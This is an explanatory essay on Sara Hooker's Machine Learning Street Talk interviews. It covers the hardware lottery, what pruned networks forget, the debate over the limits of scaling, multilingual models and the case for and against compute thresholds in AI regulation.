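# Sara Hooker on Machine Learning Street Talk: the hardware lottery, scaling and compute thresholds

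## The 2020 episode: how hardware decides which research ideas win

Sara Hooker is a machine-learning researcher known for arguing that computer hardware shapes which ideas in AI succeed. She worked as a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and completed a doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In 2022 she became the first head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and she later became Cohere's vice president of research. She left in 2025 and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy to build models that keep adapting without ever-larger training runs, according to *Sara Hooker*, a biography published by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

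Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is an interview podcast about AI that Tim Scarfe runs. Hooker was a guest on 20 October 2020, mainly to discuss her essay "The Hardware Lottery". She returned on 23 December 2022 to talk about fairness, interpretability and language models, and on 18 July 2024 to argue against using the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate. The 2020 conversation, with Scarfe, Yannic Kilcher and Sayak Paul, ran for two and a half hours.

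A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and training changes them, example by example, to reduce the network's errors. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own parameters and adds up the products, so a whole layer's work amounts to a matrix multiplication. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, can run almost any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is less versatile but performs many simple operations at once.

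### Why neural networks had to wait

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a line of research prevails because it suits the available chips and programming tools, not because it is better than its rivals. Her history begins with general-purpose chips, whose transistor counts manufacturers doubled about every two years for decades. Between 1980 and 2010, microprocessors became roughly a thousand times faster. Anyone who paid for a specialised chip risked seeing the next general-purpose chip overtake it. Hooker cites figures of $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over chip development, so they reasonably took the hardware as given and worked around it.

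The available hardware was bad at matrix multiplication. The sums in a matrix multiplication do not depend on one another, so a machine could do them all at once, but a CPU of the period worked through its instructions one at a time and fetched its data from memory through a single channel. Training quickly used up that channel's capacity, and networks with many layers were out of reach.

Most of the ideas behind deep networks existed long before the field accepted them. Hooker dates backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter should change, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Researchers combined it with convolutional networks, the standard design for images, in 1989. She says the field then took three decades to accept deep networks, though the gap between 1989 and the image-recognition results of 2011 and 2012 is closer to two. A series of essays had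 also argued for parallel hardware in the early 1980s. Companies and laboratories built unusual machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but its maker went bankrupt once funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. There were too few customers to pay for the next version.

Video games created the demand for GPUs, which draw images by doing many small calculations in parallel. In the 2000s, researchers found that they could also use these chips to train neural networks. Hooker calls this rescue of neural networks a fluke because nobody had designed GPUs for that.

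Her most striking example compares two experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The original papers support her point that far less hardware was needed, but not her second figure. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) spread a network of one billion parameters over 1,000 machines and trained it for three days on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. Individual units came to respond to faces, cats or human bodies. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) replicated some of these experiments on three machines. Each machine had two quad-core processors and four GPUs, which makes 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs in all. Hooker's figure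 seems to come from misreading the specification of a single server. Either way, the GPU system was far cheaper. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put its cost at about $20,000 and that of Google's equipment at about $1 million.

The essay leaves out a smaller hardware lottery within the GPU experiment. GPUs made the idea practical only after the researchers changed the network to suit the chip. Each unit in the network looked at only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the parameter matrix were zero, and GPUs handle such matrices poorly. Coates and colleagues' first code reached 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then altered the network so that whole blocks of units shared the same patch. This turned the work into many small, dense matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

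Hooker makes a similar argument about programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, which handle logical expressions well. Both languages suited symbolic AI, the attempt to write down knowledge as explicit rules, but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Better tools came slowly, with a neural-network toolbox for the Matlab programming system in the early 1990s and the Lush and Torch libraries in 2002. Cause and effect are harder to separate here than with GPUs. GPUs were not designed with neural networks in mind, whereas a field already committed to symbolic AI had good reason to write and teach languages that suited it. LISP's popularity may therefore be as much a result of the field's preference for symbolic AI as a cause of it.

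### Capsule networks

For a modern case Hooker turns to capsule networks, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, proposed as a new design for recognising images. Convolutional networks cope badly with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. An ordinary unit outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers whose overall length stands for how likely it is that some object or part is present, and whose direction stands for properties such as its angle. Layers of capsules are connected by a procedure called routing by agreement:

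1. Each lower capsule produces a prediction of what each higher capsule's output should be.
2. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives into a vector *s*, using weights that start out equal.
3. A "squashing" function keeps the direction of *s* but forces its length to between 0 and 1, giving the output *v* = (|*s*|² / (1 + |*s*|²)) · (*s* / |*s*|).
4. Links whose predictions agree with *v* grow stronger, links whose predictions disagree grow weaker, and the procedure returns to step 2.

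*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) explains that the loop runs both in training and when the finished network is in use. It therefore adds computation every time the network runs, and very little of that computation looks like one large matrix multiplication.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) reported that capsule operations ran reasonably well on a CPU but were hard to run quickly on GPUs or on Google's own neural-network chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). GPUs and TPUs depend on kernels, small programs that specialists tune by hand, each for one common operation, and no kernel existed for capsules. Rebuilding the calculation from operations that already had kernels meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. A compiler could instead generate a new kernel, but when Barham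 and Isard tested that approach on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search still produced code eight times slower than the best available.

The problem was partly in the software, however. In one trial a compiler took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-tuned GPU code, so the chip could perform better than programmers had managed. But a full program needs many kernels. Barham and Isard concluded that chips, compilers and programming languages had developed around the same few operations, and that each now made the others harder to change. The case shows that a researcher with an unusual design has to do a lot of work before learning whether it is any good. It does not show that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones, and Hooker does not say they would have.

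Hooker proposes specialised programming languages, which could let researchers state what a calculation should do and leave the details of each chip to the compiler. Automatic tuning could adjust a program to the chip it runs on, and better profiling tools could show researchers where the hardware limits their work. For hardware with no immediate market, such as chips that imitate neurons or compute with light, she wants sustained public money alongside private investment. DARPA had committed $1.5 billion to a microelectronics programme in 2018, and China had announced a $47 billion semiconductor fund. She doubted that even these sums would be enough, because chips made of new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop.

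### Luck, merit and the history of invention

In its notes to the episode *Sara Hooker* (2020), Machine Learning Street Talk asked whether the hardware lottery is "really just the story of all innovation?" Every invention has to wait for others, and an example from Hooker's own essay fits that pattern. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. If the hardware lottery means only that ideas need tools, it is true but not very informative.

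Hooker also makes a more specific claim, that specialised chips are making it more expensive to try unusual ideas. General-purpose chips were slow but served every idea about equally. A chip built around matrix multiplication speeds up some ideas enormously and others hardly at all. Manufacturers will build such a chip only for a use they expect to last more than three years, so they design for models that already make money. This claim is more useful than her general one because it could turn out to be false.

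The essay's weak point is its evidence about ideas that failed. Nobody can test what would have happened with different chips, and Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual". Her historical examples are also ideas that eventually won, because those are the ones people remember. An idea that failed for lack of hardware leaves much the same record as one that was simply bad.

Another problem with the definition is that it contrasts suiting the hardware with being superior, when a method that gets more out of the machines people own is superior in one sense. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two engineers at Google DeepMind, make this argument on the blog Computer Architecture Today, writing that deep learning "won fair and square" because it kept improving as researchers gave it more computation. They also warn that the dominance of a single approach may merely hide the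 lottery. The history of neural networks supports this warning. Between 1989 and 2012, the basic method changed far less than the price of running it, so anyone who had judged it by results per dollar in 1989 would have dropped it. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep studying alternatives, even while they use the methods that run most efficiently on today's chips.

### What it costs to change chips

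Three years after the essay, Hooker and others measured part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023). They tested the three main machine learning frameworks, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. From each they took the 20 most used functions and a random sample of the rest, 191 functions in all, and ran the frameworks' own tests on a GPU and on a TPU. They counted a function as failing if any of its tests did not run.

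| Framework | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Working functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

More than 80 percent of the PyTorch functions took over ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function went from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. Popular functions were no more reliable than obscure ones, and 46 percent of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Failure rates were almost the same on a newer GPU.

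These figures probably overstate the slowdown in daily work. As Mince and colleagues acknowledge, their tests finish in moments, whereas real training runs for a long time. They tested only two GPU models and two TPU models, with software versions that are now several years old. The failure rates are firmer evidence, because a missing function stops a program however long it would run.

Google's engineers designed JAX with TPUs in mind, but it still ran almost everything on the GPU. Frameworks can evidently work across chips when their makers plan for it. This supports Hooker's hope for portable software and weakens any suggestion that specialised hardware must lock researchers in. The study measures how hard it is to leave mainstream hardware and software, but it can't show whether researchers would find better ideas if they did.

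### The transformer as a lottery winner

Recent work applies Hooker's idea mostly to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention computes weights that set how much information each token (a word or a piece of one) receives from every other token. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) shows that the equations match those of graph neural networks, an older family of models that represent data as points joined by links and update each point from the points it is linked to. A transformer is a graph neural network in which every point is linked to every other and attention sets the weights.

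A transformer handles all the exchanges together in a few dense matrix multiplications. A typical graph network has to look up each point's neighbours, collect their data from scattered places in memory and send the results back. On current GPUs, this makes it orders of magnitude slower to train than a transformer, except on very sparse or extremely large graphs. This is why Joshi describes transformers as graph networks "currently winning the hardware lottery".

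This comparison is about as close as anyone has come to the missing counterfactual, because the two designs use nearly the same mathematics but differ in how well they fit the chip. But Joshi also credits the transformer with real advantages. It can relate distant parts of its input without anyone specifying the links beforehand, and with enough data it can learn the local patterns that are built into graph networks. Its fit to the hardware was also partly deliberate, since one motive for the design was that earlier language models, which read a sentence one word at a time, were too slow to train on Google's huge collections of translated text.

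Researchers are still removing the parts of the transformer that suit the chips least. *LENS* (2026) targets two steps, one that rescales numbers between layers and one that turns scores into weights, because neither maps onto matrix multiplication and chip designers have to provide extra circuits or workarounds for both. Hardware also changes to suit models. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), early image generators ran on GPUs because the chips happened to suit their arithmetic, but by 2022 manufacturers were adapting their chips to transformers. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) sees a benefit in this adaptation because it concentrates effort on what already works. He also sees a danger that it may leave other approaches without efficient hardware, such as models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage.

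Software may now tie the field to GPUs more than the chips themselves do. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes GPUs' continued dominance mainly to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the libraries built around it. Rival chips match or exceed the specifications of Nvidia's but struggle to displace them, because customers would have to rewrite and retune so much code.

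Researchers have some power to change this. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would rather make the successful chips more flexible. They cite the GPU as a precedent, because it could be used beyond games only after Nvidia had made it programmable enough for scientific work.

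How much this matters depends on whether the next advances come from giving deep networks more data and computation, which Hooker left open in 2020. If they do, chips built for deep networks are a sensible bet, and little is lost by neglecting the alternatives. She thought that bet risky, partly because the returns from adding parameters already seemed to be shrinking.

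## Whether bigger models are better: scaling, rare cases, languages and open research

Hooker's doubts about ever-larger networks come partly from experiments in which she made networks smaller by pruning them, which means setting some of their parameters to zero so that those parameters no longer affect the output. Engineers prune networks to fit them onto phones and other small devices, and by the late 2010s they knew they could remove most parameters with little loss of average accuracy. Hooker wanted to know which predictions pruning changed.

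### What pruned networks lose

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They pruned the networks during training, gradually removing the parameters closest to zero until a chosen share was gone. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs. Removing 90 percent of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.68 to 72.60 percent. But in 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses in some classes were far larger than the gains in others.

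For about one test image in ten, most of the pruned networks gave a different answer from most of the full ones. These images were hard even for the full networks, which classified only 40 percent of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, some sensitive to pruning and some not. Of the sensitive images, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. A fifth of the sensitive images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Some of what the networks lost through pruning was therefore of little value. Hooker and colleagues wondered whether researchers were adding parameters to solve a problem they could solve better by cleaning their data.

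The rare cases in a dataset can be groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Their dataset, CelebA, also records whether each person is male and whether they look young. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. Removing 95 percent of the parameters lowered average accuracy from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. False positives, in which the network labels a non-blond person blond, rose by 6.32 percent for women, 49.54 percent for men and 101.88 percent for older men.

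Those percentages are relative to rates that were very low for men. Applying them to the rates for the full network gives a less one-sided picture:

| Group | Non-blond people labelled blond, full network | Same, pruned network | Blond people missed, full network | Same, pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Older men | 1.1% | 2.3% | 66.9% | 71.5% |

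Even after pruning, the network wrongly labelled men blond less often than women. The share of blond people it missed rose more for women than for men, while total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age was clearer, with errors rising 36 percent for older people and 21 percent for younger people. The network's worst failure was missing most blond men, which it already did before pruning. Pruning redistributed errors in ways that average accuracy did not show, but which group was hurt most depends on the type of error measured.

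Training time also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used the same network design on CelebA and trained it for up to 100 passes through the data, because longer training gave higher accuracy and less bias. Some of the harm that Hooker and colleagues measured may therefore come from stopping training early.

Interpretability and fairness took up more than half an hour of the 52-minute conversation in MLST's *#92* (2022), and MLST lists the CelebA study among the references.

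Hooker concludes from these experiments that networks learn common patterns early, even when the network is small, because training reduces average error and common patterns dominate that average. Rare patterns contribute little to it and need more parameters or longer training. Datasets contain a great many rare patterns, which researchers call the long tail. In the 2025 lecture slides *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker writes that 90 percent of a network's parameters are used to memorise very rare examples. On this view, a laboratory that enlarges a model uses enormous resources to learn a small part of the data.

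The experiments don't fully support the 90 percent figure. They show what a network gets wrong with only a tenth of its parameters, not what the other nine-tenths do in an intact network. According to the 2019 study, networks that start out small also don't match large ones pruned during training, so the extra parameters evidently help a network learn, even if it can later do without them. The claim that extra capacity benefits rare cases most does hold up. Money spent on that capacity is wasted if the rare cases are mislabelled crabs, but it may be well spent if they are unusual patients or uncommon languages.

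### Small models that beat large ones

In a well-known 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued the opposing view, that general methods that can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into AI. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, denies that size explains which models are best, but she accepts that scaling has delivered large gains and is the safest route to more. A company can plan a bigger model a quarter ahead, which is hard to do with a new idea.

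Hooker's evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, from her laboratory at Cohere, outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. She also tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and recorded each day's best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The average of those scores rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent in two years. A growing number of large models also scored below the best small one.

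That last trend is weaker than it looks. Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard, so the number of mediocre large models would have grown anyway, and the comparison is between them and the best small model at the time. The leaderboard's questions were also public, so developers could tune their models to them, deliberately or not. Among the best models of each size, larger ones still do better. Hooker acknowledges in her slides that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The highest-ranked model of known size there was DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters.

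A more basic problem is that the number of parameters is only half of what determines training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The other half is the amount of text. For each token, running a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A standard estimate follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

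The developers' token counts put Hooker's examples in a different order:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |

Llama-3 8B took almost twice as much computation to train as BLOOM, despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens of text per parameter, and Llama-3 8B on nearly 1,900. BLOOM is therefore a poor example of the limits of scaling, because its developers scaled up the number of parameters but not the amount of training text. Aya's better performance than BLOOM is thus weaker evidence of those limits than the gap in size suggests.

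The Falcon comparison is much better evidence for Hooker. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the training compute, and it appeared only seven months later. Something other than compute must have made up the difference, and Hooker describes several candidates. Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from the training data. In one experiment cited in her slides, a model trained on 30 percent of the original data beat one trained on all of it. Developers also improve a model after its main training run by teaching it to follow instructions or training it on people's preferences between answers. This post-training adds little to the total compute.

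Another of her candidates is distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one has written. The small model's success then depends partly on the money spent on the large one, so small models might improve more slowly if nobody trained large ones.

Small models also cost less to run, an advantage unrelated to the limits of scaling. Each token that Falcon 180B produces takes about 22 times as much computation as one from Llama-3 8B. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a small model for far longer than would otherwise make sense. Model sizes may then stop growing while training compute continues to rise.

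### Whether scaling has stopped paying

By 2025 Hooker was arguing that the returns from scaling were running out. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she repeated the Llama and Aya comparisons and looked for progress instead in synthetic training data that developers can shape as they go, better interfaces, and inference-time compute (the computation a model uses while it answers). She also argued that scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute, are reliable only for the error in the main training run.

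That error does fall slowly. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the error, so on the original scaling curve accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11 percent, and halving it takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute. But returns were diminishing at this rate from the beginning, including in the years when larger models went from writing broken paragraphs to working programs. A small fall in the average error can be worth a great deal, so the curve alone can't show when scaling stops being worthwhile.

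Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, benefits if customers and investors decide that scaling is finished. It raised $50 million from investors led by Emergence Capital, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*. She told Kahn that most laboratories would stop quadrupling the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". The company wants models to adapt to a task without changing their main parameters. One of its methods chooses among small add-on networks based on the question, and another changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Her doubts about scaling are years older than the company, so the company is more likely a result of her views than the reason for them.

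Other researchers have also reported diminishing returns. Murray, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes work by the research group MIT FutureTech suggesting that systems built with limited resources could soon perform about as well as the leading large models. But when many people in the industry were declaring model scaling dead in late 2024, the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* called this premature.

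TechCrunch's *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* reported in 2025 that returns from the main training run were diminishing, but that laboratories had found other ways to improve their models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked, and they built reasoning models that spend longer on a problem before answering. Both approaches use a lot of computation. One study of how reinforcement learning scales reportedly cost more than $4 million.

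Gains from the main training run may not be exhausted either. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Climbing the Scaling Wall*, said that Google's Gemini 3 was the first real test of the original scaling law in some time, and that the law had held. An investor's remark is weak evidence, since outsiders rarely know how much computation went into a model. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a practitioner's essay from August 2026, still treats the gains from larger models and more compute as the foundation of the whole industry, but warns that they are harder to obtain than people assume.

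Results from frontier models make it hard to argue that progress has stalled. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed his forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. He had expected models to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, and they reached 94 percent by September. Although the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from size, reinforcement learning or better methods, it does show that the laboratories with the most computing power kept finding productive uses for it.

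A technique that lets a small model match last year's large one will often improve this year's large one too, so better methods don't compete with computation in the way the phrase "death of scaling" implies. The rapid improvement of small models is good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to ability, but only weak evidence that more computation no longer helps. Hooker's preferred direction also depends on computation, but at a different stage. She told Kahn that computation at inference gives "way more bang" than the main training run.

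### Languages and access to research

Language models work best in English and a few other widely written languages. Most of the world's languages have far less text for training and fewer tests to reveal a model's mistakes. Many of their speakers also have less money for computing. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) called this shortage of both data and computing power the "low-resource double bind". In their paper of that name, which MLST lists among the references for the 2022 episode, they pruned systems that translated from English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German. Pruning preserved performance on common kinds of sentence and harmed it on rare ones, much as in the image experiments. But it made the systems more robust on text very unlike their training data.

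The languages in a multilingual model share the same parameters, though each has its own vocabulary and grammar. At a fixed size, the model therefore tends to do worse in each language than a model devoted to that language alone. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Hooker points out that a multilingual model needs more computation for every language it covers.

Aya was Cohere For AI's attempt to narrow the gap. According to Kahn, about 3,000 people from 119 countries took part. Fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote and corrected instructions and answers, producing about 204,000 examples. The project combined these with translated and reformatted datasets to make a collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages. In February 2024 it released the data and Aya 101, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that covers 101 languages.

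Its successor, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages because Cohere For AI wanted to give each one a larger share of the model's capacity. Later models did well for their size. Hooker reports that Aya Expanse, with 32 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, on a private test run by the company Scale AI, although the test was in Japanese, which is not a neglected language. Careful data can evidently make up for a great deal of size, but when it can't, developers have to leave some languages out, as Cohere For AI did when it went from 101 languages to 23. Speakers of the omitted languages have the most to gain from larger models, provided that someone collects the text to train them.

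Hooker bases her case for open research on the same inequality. As experiments became more expensive, universities fell behind companies, and the companies began to publish less. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her complaint that the demand for computation "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress". At Cohere For AI she ran a programme for new researchers and gave out more than 150 research grants across 20 countries. The grants totalled just over $200,000, or about $1,300 each, compared with $4 million for the reinforcement-learning study.

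She has given two different forecasts of whether academics will catch up. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she hopes that weaker returns from computation will make clever ideas count for more again. In her 2025 slides she predicts a wider divide, because models that learn through interaction favour whoever controls the setting where people use them. The second forecast seems more plausible, because a university can't easily obtain millions of users to learn from, even if it can test a new way of choosing data on a small model.

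Researchers with enough hardware to run the best open-weight models can study and adapt something close to the state of the art without paying to train it, but they depend on a few well-funded companies to keep releasing the parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model trailed them by about six months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

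## The 2024 episode: the case against compute thresholds, and the replies

Hooker argued in "On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy", which she posted on 8 July 2024, that if a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities, a law that uses training compute to identify dangerous models may pick the wrong ones. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra legal duties. The US executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

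Ten days later she discussed the paper with Tim Scarfe on MLST. The discussion takes up about 25 of the episode's 66 minutes, according to the show notes in Metacast's *Why US AI Act Compute Thresholds Are Misguided* (2024). The episode's title refers to a US AI Act, but there was no such act. MLST disclosed in the notes that this was the third video in a partnership with Cohere, Hooker's employer. It added that nobody had told it what to say and that it had cut nothing from the interview.

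That month Cohere's research arm made the same case to lawmakers in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company had little obvious reason to want the thresholds removed. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had passed the EU's threshold, and none of them came from Cohere, so the rule, if anything, burdened Cohere's larger rivals.

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risk, but each prediction is loose. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would undergo tests, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer has to take.

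Compute is a practical basis for a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. Hooker acknowledges some of these advantages, and also that the count does not depend on the type of chip.

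### Compute and danger

Hooker's first objection is that the number of operations used to train a model does not measure how dangerous it is. Developers can train two models with the same amount of compute and teach only one to refuse harmful requests, but a threshold treats both alike. Cohere adds that danger depends on the training data and on where people use the model. It compares counting operations to judging electrical safety by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

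Suppose a company offers the same model in two versions, a public one with strong safeguards against misuse and one without them for approved researchers. The second would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but both would have taken the same compute to train.

But a first filter should treat them alike, because the dangerous abilities belong to the shared model, and someone has to test that model to find out what the safeguards must block. Hooker's objection would defeat the case for a law that banned or licensed models by compute alone, but it is much weaker against a law that uses compute to decide which models to test.

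A compute threshold used as a filter can still miss dangerous models that fall below it. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but that both problems appear far below 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler would address such harms with rules that apply to every model or to particular uses, such as hiring, and they think most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all. Hooker also worries that governments, which have few technical experts, may assign them to future dangers at the expense of present ones.

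### Gains after training

Training compute also leaves out much of what developers do to improve a finished model. They can have it write several answers and choose the best, reason step by step, search the web or read a whole book before replying. Hooker groups many of these methods under inference-time compute and writes that they can bring gains of "between 5x and 20x of base level post-training performance".

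Her source, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), instead estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores higher on a test after an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need compute *C′* to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is then *C′*/*C*. Most of the enhancements it examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

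One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the extra training was therefore worth at least a 20-fold increase in compute, while using only about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original run. On the scaling curve described earlier, 20 times the compute lowers the average text-prediction error by only about 14 percent, so this gain does not mean that Toolformer is 20 times better at anything.

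The corrected figure still supports Hooker's argument, because the thresholds are set in training compute. The EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten. An enhancement with a gain of 20 could make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations perform, on one kind of task, like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. But the gains are often limited to particular tasks. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on tests of instruction-following and no effect on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single estimate.

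Heim and Koessler replied that regulators should count only the main training run. Later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and including it would require recounting compute for every modified version. Regulators could instead set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer, and evaluators could test models with their tools and other enhancements. They doubted that such enhancements would make up for several generations of scaling, partly because some work better on larger models.

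This advice is now outdated, because reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition to training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute in the main training run as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU's threshold may miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" very broadly. Compute for reinforcement learning is at least easy to include, since developers do this training before release and know how much compute they used. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter essay from autumn 2024, had already suggested counting it.

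Inference compute is harder to include because users pay for much of it after release. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch the first model and miss the second. Ansari found no obligation tied to inference in the EU, US or UK rules, but would still keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also discusses the limits of training thresholds but finds no better way yet to evaluate existential risks.

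### What counts as an operation

Even someone who accepts training compute as a filter has to know how to count it, and the laws left much of the method open. Many leading models, for example, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Hooker recommends counting the compute used to train every expert, rather than only those active when the model answers.

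The choice can decide whether a law applies. Take an invented model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Using the active parameters, the estimate from the previous section gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 600 billion parameters gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold, but that figure includes operations that no chip performed. Counting only the operations performed gives the lower figure, and it still covers the training of every expert because different tokens pass through different experts. A sentence in the official guidance could settle which count to use.

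Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar problem. Developers can save memory by storing parameters as less precise numbers, sometimes as integers. The US order counted integer and floating-point operations alike, although a low-precision operation usually contributes less to performance. The EU's threshold is defined only in floating-point operations, so a developer could argue that integer operations don't count. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to refer to "operations" instead.

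Compute thresholds are harder to apply to reused models. One developer may download another's model and continue training it, and a third may combine the result with other models. Products often pass a request through several models in sequence or let models call one another as agents. Hooker found no guidance on whether to add the models' training compute together. Adding it could push a chain of weak models over the threshold, but counting each model separately could leave out a system that is much more capable than any model in it.

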